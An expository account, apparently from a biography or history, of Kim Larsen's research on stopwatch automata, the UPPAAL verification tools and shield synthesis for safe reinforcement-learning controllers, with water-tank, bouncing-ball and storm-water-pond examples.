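Franck Cassez, a researcher from Nantes, worked on this problem with Larsen during a visit to Aalborg in late 1999. *The Impressive Power of Stopwatches* (Cassez and Larsen, 2000) compares timed automata extended with stopwatches to linear hybrid automata, a much richer model. In a linear hybrid automaton, variables can rise or fall at different constant rates, or at unknown rates within fixed limits, and guards can compare weighted sums of them. Such an automaton can model, for example, a water tank whose level rises by one centimetre per second when the pump is on and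 falls by two when it is off.

They proved that the two models accept the same timed languages, meaning the same sequences of actions with their times. Their stopwatch automata need one further feature, delays that an observer does not see or count. Suppose that a variable x starts at 0, grows at an unknown rate between 1 and 2, and triggers an action on reaching 2. The action can then happen at any time from 1 to 2. A stopwatch automaton can produce the same behaviour in three stages:

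1. Keep x at 0 while a clock t measures the visible waiting time, d.
2. Stop t and let x run, unseen, for exactly d.
3. Let x run, still unseen, for any further period up to d.

By then x lies between d and 2d. The action requires x to be exactly 2, so d must lie between 1 and 2. Cassez and Larsen handled variables that decrease by subtracting one stopwatch from another. Their translation needs at most 3k + 3 stopwatches for a hybrid automaton with k variables.

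Earlier work had shown that reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, so no program can answer every reachability question about them correctly and always finish. The equivalence means that the ability to stop a clock is enough to make reachability undecidable.

Cassez and Larsen responded with an approximation that reuses difference bound matrices. These matrices are exact for ordinary clocks, which all advance together and so keep the same differences during a delay, but not when a clock can be stopped. For example, a job that needs 10 time units of work and pauses once, at an unknown moment, for exactly 2 always finishes at time 12. During the pause, total time equals work done plus time paused, but a matrix that records only pairs of clocks cannot store a relation between three. A simple update drops the limit on total time minus work done, because total time advances while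 work done does not. The remaining entries imply only that this difference lies between 0 and 12, so the job appears to finish at any time from 10 to 22.

UPPAAL has this weakness in practice. *Stopwatches in UPPAAL* (Løvengreen, 2024), a course note from the Technical University of Denmark, reports that the tool cannot verify either limit on the finishing time for a job of this kind. UPPAAL does give exact limits when the pause starts at a known moment and only its length varies.

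The approximation contains every state that the system can reach, and sometimes others, so if the search finds no missed deadline, the system never misses one. But a missed deadline that the search does find may occur only in a state that the system never reaches, so UPPAAL may wrongly reject a set of tasks that a processor could schedule.

In *Interview with Franck Cassez and Kim G. Larsen*, Luca (2022) asked the two about their paper 22 years later. Larsen had found the equivalence the most surprising and challenging result, but he thought the approximate method had been extremely important in getting developers of embedded systems to adopt UPPAAL. He added that he and Cassez had never thoroughly examined how well the method works on translated hybrid automata. The paper reported success on a handful of examples, including the water tank and a gas burner.

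Cassez openly acknowledged the false alarms. He and François Laroussinie looked for a useful class of stopwatch automata without them from 2003 to 2005, but never found one. He did not think this mattered much in practice, because engineers usually want to schedule one particular set of tasks and can refine their model until the false alarm disappears. That is reasonable, but the engineer must still work out whether an alarm is false, and refinement is not guaranteed to settle the question.

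The paper won a CONCUR Test-of-Time Award in 2022. According to CONCUR's *tot award* (2022), the jury was surprised that such a mild extension reached the full power of linear hybrid automata, and also cited its use in scheduling.

### Variants, users and the CAV Award

The researchers built several specialised tools on UPPAAL's code:

- CORA finds the cheapest way to reach a goal when time and steps have costs.
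- TRON tests a running device against its model.
- COVER generates sets of tests from a model in advance.
- TIGA computes a strategy, a rule that tells a controller which action to take in each state, against an environment that it cannot control.
- TIMES checks whether tasks can meet their deadlines and produces schedules.
- PORT checks systems built from components.
- PRO, since discontinued, calculated limits on the probability of reaching a state.
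- SMC estimates probabilities from many random simulations.
- ECDAR checks whether one timed specification refines another.
- Stratego combines strategies with machine learning.

Larsen, Cassez and colleagues published the algorithm behind TIGA in 2005, and later used the tool to compute a controller for a hydraulic system.

In 2013 Larsen, Pettersson and Wang Yi shared the CAV Award, which the Computer-Aided Verification conference gives for fundamental contributions to its field. They received the award and $10,000 in Saint Petersburg on 17 July. The citation honours them "for developing UPPAAL", which it calls "the foremost tool suite for the automated analysis and verification of real-time systems". IDEA4CPS's *Kim G. Larsen receives prestigious CAV award* (2013) adds that they were the first winners from outside North America, and lists Novo Nordisk, Terma, Toyota, Bosch and General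 Motors among the companies that had used the tool.

According to the official announcement by CAV (2013), UPPAAL had been downloaded more than 100,000 times and its tutorial papers had thousands of citations. The downloads include those by students, repeat installations and downloads by people who gave up, so they show wide interest but not how many products UPPAAL improved. Payment by companies is better evidence of its value to industry. The developers had founded UP4ALL by 2010 to sell a commercial version, which had licensed users in industry by 2013.

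### Keeping the tool alive

By 2010 the checking engine had grown to more than 200,000 lines of C++, with another 40,000 lines of Java for the interface. In their own account from that year, the developers were fairly gloomy about maintenance. Doctoral and master's students wrote most of the code and left after finishing their theses. Universities gave little credit for maintenance, and there were few places to publish work on it. The only real documentation was the comments in the code, and the code had become too complicated for many newcomers. The engine could not use several processor cores, was built for 32-bit machines, and could hold only one system at a time.

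UPPAAL's proofs depend on a program that has not itself been proved correct. Verification research was not advanced enough for the developers to prove code of that size and difficulty correct, so they relied on testing. Whenever they fixed an error, they added the example that had exposed it to an automatic test suite.

In their view, a modular design and a few people who stayed for a long time kept the tool going. The engine passes each zone through a chain of components, one for each operation, and a new variant can replace some components and keep the rest. Some of the technical limits have since gone. According to Uppaal's *Changelog*, 64-bit versions for Linux and Mac appeared in July 2011.

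Version 5.0 came out on 21 June 2023 and combined ordinary model checking, TIGA, SMC and Stratego in one program. Aalborg University's *The new version of UPPAAL gathers the best in one tool* (2023) reports that Larsen said at the launch that people had applied UPPAAL to traffic management, district heating, rainwater and measures against COVID-19. He also thanked the many colleagues who had built it. Uppaal's *Team* lists more than 40 past developers, including Pettersson, and a current team of six, including Larsen. The Aalborg group now maintains and distributes the tool.

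According to Uppaal's *Academic Licenses*, version 5.0.0 is still the stable release in late 2026, and a test version of 5.1 is also available. Universities can use UPPAAL free for non-commercial work, while companies, national research agencies and private users need a paid licence. The latest separate releases of two older variants, TRON and TIGA, date from 2009 and 2014. The group released two new prototypes in 2026, one in May for computing compact shields, which restrict a controller to safe actions, and one in July for a logic about what competing players can achieve in a timed system.

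## Safe machine learning: the ERC and Villum projects

The original UPPAAL checks a controller that an engineer has already designed. Larsen's two largest personal grants funded work on controllers that a program develops through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method for maximizing rewards or minimizing penalties. These controllers often perform well on average, but the training doesn't guarantee how they will behave in the worst case.

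### LASSO and S4OS

LASSO (Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems) began in 2015 with an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros from the European Research Council. According to LASSO's *Highest Recognition for Danish Professor's Quest for Better IT*, no Danish computer scientist had won an Advanced Grant before, and about eight per cent of that year's 2,287 applications succeeded. Larsen's main partners were Radu Mardare and Manfred Jaeger of Aalborg and Axel Legay of INRIA.

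The plan was to combine model checking with machine learning. Model checking can guarantee that a system will work, but the models are very complex and hard to build. Machine learning makes good use of whatever information is available but gives no guarantee. Larsen compared model checking to a car's brakes, which have to work every time and on time, and machine learning to its radio, which does not have to be 100 per cent reliable.

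The project's last report, CORDIS's *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers the period up to April 2022. One result was a theory of how close two models are. Bisimulation only classifies processes as equivalent or not. In an example from Larsen's work with Skou, two processes accept b after a with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, so they are not bisimilar. A distance puts them 1/6 apart, so an engineer can decide whether the difference matters. The researchers also found faster algorithms and data structures, and this work won two best paper awards.

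The project's most practically useful result was the development of UPPAAL Stratego, which computes safe, near-optimal strategies. Alexandre David, Larsen and three others had presented the tool in 2015, shortly before the project began. The researchers applied it to home automation, cruise control, traffic lights, drone fleets and small-satellite mission planning. CORDIS reports that industry adopted the approach much faster than expected, but describes the transfer to outside partners as still under way.

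In 2021 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden gave Larsen DKK 30 million for S4OS, a project on "safe, small, secure and optimal" strategies. Small strategies are useful because a controller may have to store them on a cheap device with little memory. According to Villum Fonden's *S4OS*, the project's methods should produce systems that are guaranteed to satisfy crucial safety and security constraints. The project started in September 2021 and runs for six years.

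Larsen made his public case for the project in Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield* (4 May 2021). He called machine learning "great for a wide range of systems", but said that problems arise in situations missing from the training data. A Tesla, for instance, may hit the side of the road if it does not recognise the objects around it. He thought engineers might have identified some of these failures in advance, because they violate obvious safety requirements. He therefore wanted learned controllers to act inside a "safety shield" whose limits researchers compute mathematically. "I am not saying that things will be 100 percent accurate", he said, but he hoped to get a long way towards that goal.

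The Tesla example shows one reason for the caveat. A shield protects against bad decisions more directly than against bad perception, because it chooses safe actions based on sensor data. If the camera misses an obstacle, the shield may allow the car to drive into it.

The 2026 press coverage of Larsen that Aalborg University lists is about quantum computing, researchers' pay and the automation of a sluice. He still writes for specialists about safe learning, including in a 52-page tutorial with Marius Mikučionis from May 2026.

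### How UPPAAL Stratego learns within limits

Stratego builds on two of the UPPAAL variants, TIGA for games and SMC for random simulation. As Goorden, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021), it works in three stages:

1. Ignore the probabilities in the model and treat the environment as an opponent who may choose any possible outcome.
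2. Compute the most permissive safe strategy, which lists for each state every action that keeps the controller safe whatever the opponent does.
3. Restore the probabilities and train a controller by reinforcement learning, using only the listed actions.

The strategy from stage 2 is the shield.

For example, a water tank's level might have to stay between 1 and 4 units. In each period, the pump adds either 0 or 2 units, and demand removes 1 or 2.

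| Level | Next level with pump on | Next level with pump off | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | below 1 | on |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | on |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | on or off |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | off |

At level 2, switching the pump off is safe if demand is 1 but empties the tank if demand is 2, so the shield allows only "on". Every level has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a level between 1 and 4, so the tank in the model never overflows or runs dry.

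The controller has something to learn only at level 3. Suppose the two demands are equally likely and the owner wants to keep the water low. Switching off at level 3 gives an average level of 2, and switching on gives an average of 3, so the controller should learn to choose "off". An owner who wanted a large reserve could keep the same shield and train the controller to choose "on".

If demand occasionally reaches 3, the level can fall from 1 to 0 even though the pump is on, as the shield requires. The calculation was correct, but only for a tank whose demand never exceeds 2. With the higher demand added to the model, neither action is safe at level 1. Levels 2 and 4 then fail because each of their actions can lead to level 1 or out of bounds, and level 3 fails last. The program would report that no safe strategy exists, so the owner would at least know to change the equipment.

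Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used a similar example with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres per second can flow in. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. They noted that their proof covers only environments that behave as the model allows.

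Shielding has more than one origin. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues credit Roderick Bloem and colleagues with coining the term and with demonstrating the method for reinforcement learning in 2017. They note that Stratego also restricts the actions available to a learner. Larsen has since written about shields for timed systems with Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

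### Shields for continuous systems

The tank has only four safe levels, but height, speed and voltage vary continuously, so a program cannot check every state one by one. Larsen worked on this problem with Asger Horn Brorholt, Peter Gjøl Jensen, Florian Lorber and Christian Schilling, and the group's later shields build on their 2023 paper.

Their main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Its state is its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce on the ground removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of its speed. The player wants to hit the ball as rarely as possible without letting it come to rest.

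The method divides the states into a grid of equal cells and treats each cell like a level of the tank. The program first discards every cell that contains a forbidden state. It then discards any cell where every action could lead to a discarded cell, and repeats this until there are no more cells to discard. For each remaining cell, the shield allows the actions that lead only to remaining cells.

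It is hard to determine which cells an action can lead to. An exact method exists for the ball but may take doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can always give the answer for systems with trigonometric functions. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulated the system from evenly spaced points in each cell. With four points per dimension, a cell for the ball has 16 starting points. When the system behaved randomly, they either spread the samples over the random values too or used the worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed.

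This sampling weakens the guarantee. If the simulator is accurate, every successor that a simulation finds is real, but the simulations can miss others. If a missed successor is unsafe, the shield may allow a dangerous action. In tests of the ball, a shield built with only two points per dimension on a grid of 900,000 cells allowed an unsafe run. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, two points per dimension produced a shield that passed its tests. With three or four points, the program found transitions that the smaller sample had missed and classified even the starting state as unsafe, so no shield was possible on that grid.

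To test the shields, the researchers let a controller choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs, because a trained controller might have avoided danger even with a weak shield. With four or more points per dimension, they found no unsafe run of the ball. At 99% confidence, a million runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about five per million. At two minutes per run, that limit would allow roughly one failure a year in continuous use, too many for a device such as a pacemaker.

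The researchers accepted this weakness in exchange for speed. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, they computed the ball's shield in 19 minutes. JuliaReach, a program that computes guaranteed outer limits on where a system can go, took 41 hours to produce a shield that was safe by construction.

They also tested four other models, with no unsafe runs in the statistical evaluation:

- In a random walk, a player must cross a finishing line in time by choosing between fast, expensive steps and slow, cheap ones.
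- In cruise control, a car must follow another closely without hitting it. The shields on a grid of 1.5 million cells took between 13 and 36 minutes.
- An industrial voltage converter must turn 10 volts into 15, give or take half a volt. The finest grid had 7 million cells and took up to 79 minutes.
- An industrial oil pump must keep the volume in a container within limits. With 1.1 million cells and four points per dimension, the computation took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

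The experiments also compared training a controller under a shield with adding the shield afterwards. In cruise control, the controller trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, against 11,371 for the one shielded only after training. The second controller had learned a strategy that relied on forbidden actions, so the shield's corrections disrupted it. Larger penalties for unsafe behaviour during training reduced the number of violations but did not rule them out, so penalties could not replace a shield.

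### Making the shields smaller

A rectangular grid works badly for some systems. A falling ball changes height and speed together, so its path cuts diagonally across the cells, and the program needs very small cells to follow it. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), Brorholt, Andreas Holck Høeg-Petersen, Larsen and Schilling changed the coordinates instead.

For the ball they used energy and velocity as the grid's coordinates. The energy per kilogram is 9.81p + v²/2, where p is the height and v the velocity, and it stays constant while the ball moves freely through the air. A ball at rest 5 metres up has the same energy as one passing 4 metres at 4.4 metres per second, so both lie in the same energy band of the grid. With height instead of velocity, the coordinates don't show whether the ball is rising or falling, and the program marks every cell unsafe.

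The new grid for the ball had 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the program computed the shield in 1.3 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with the earlier time of 19 minutes, but that was for the grid of 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells had taken just over two minutes in 2023, so a fairer estimate of the speed-up is probably about a hundredfold, rather than nearly a thousandfold.

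The gains for the other two models were smaller. For a satellite avoiding obstacles, the researchers replaced the usual coordinates with angle and distance from the centre, which shrank the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and cut the time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The method works best when someone already understands the physics. For a cart balancing a pole, the researchers knew of no useful constant quantity, so they fitted a curve to a rough version of the shield. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400, and the time from about half a second to a quarter of a second.

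In 2025 the group built shield computation into UPPAAL itself. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) describes a tool that computes a shield from an ordinary UPPAAL model and then compresses it. Larsen's other co-authors were Jensen, Mikučionis, Schilling and Andrzej Wąsowski of the IT University of Copenhagen. The tool merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangular regions, and stores these as a tree of simple questions such as "is the velocity below 3?". The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

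| Model | Cells | Time to compute | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Coshy also supports a change of coordinates. When energy replaced height, the ball example needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging reduced the cells to 79 regions.

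The ball example also shows why the shield is necessary. A controller trained only to save effort learned never to hit the ball, so the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the trained controller hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and none of its 10,000 runs failed.

Coshy is easier to use than the 2023 prototype, but its treatment of chance is weaker. In 2023 the researchers had worked out by hand, for each model, how to cover the random values evenly. Coshy draws them at random, and the user decides how often to repeat the draw. For the converter and the random walk, the researchers used 20 draws per starting point. Twenty draws from one point will miss an outcome with probability 1/100 about 82% of the time, although neighbouring points may catch it. The evidence from testing is also thinner than in 2023, with 10,000 runs per shield instead of a million.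 (The paper states that the shields are at least 99.47% safe. Ten thousand runs without a failure support 99.947%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.)

### Storm water

Larsen's group has applied Stratego extensively to water management, partly through an Aalborg-led Danish project on verifiable AI for autonomous systems. Aalborg University's *Verifiable and safe AI for Autonomous Systems* says the project aimed to produce easy-to-use verification tools and lists Larsen and Thomas Dyhre Nielsen as contacts. The partners were the IT University of Copenhagen, Grundfos, the technology firm Seluxit and the water utilities HOFOR and Aarhus Vand. The IT University of Copenhagen lists DKK 3.7 million from Innovation Fund Denmark and dates the project from March 2021 to September 2025.

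The best-documented application, which LASSO helped fund, is a pond south of Aarhus that collects rain from nearby streets and releases it into a stream. The pond must not overflow, but it should hold water as long as possible so that polluting particles can sink to the bottom. These aims conflict, since a full pond cleans the water best and has the least room for the next storm.

The outflow is currently fixed at a limit of 95 litres per second. Goorden and colleagues simulated a valve that could switch hourly between 25%, 100% and 150% of this flow. They used rain records from three days in September 2019 and allowed the timing and intensity to vary by 10%. When the water started 100 centimetres above its permanent level, the fixed outflow led to an overflow in one of five plotted runs, and the expected overflow time was 1.8 minutes. The learned controller avoided overflow in all five runs,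 but its penalty for poor settling of particles was 22% higher. When the water started at 150 centimetres, Stratego found no strategy that could rule out an overflow. The researchers suggested using this result as a flood warning.

A longer study of the same problem, *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds* (2024), aimed to minimise the duration of overflows rather than rule them out. In a heavy-rain scenario, the learned strategies cut the probability of an overflow from 10–19% to under 5%, but particle settling fell by 7%. With little rain, settling improved by 26%. When the program recalculated its strategy during operation, it reduced overflow time by 95% and improved settling by 29% in one heavy-rain scenario, compared with the fixed outflow.

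All of these results come from simulations of the pond, not from using Stratego to control a real valve. The 2021 model also assumed that the controller knew the exact water level. In *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, Kim, Goorden and colleagues relaxed this assumption by computing strategies from noisy sensor readings. The group has since moved on to sewers. In *Minimizing Combined Sewer Overflows with Online Model-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Nielsen and colleagues combined Stratego with a simulation of a Danish storm-water tunnel and historical weather data.
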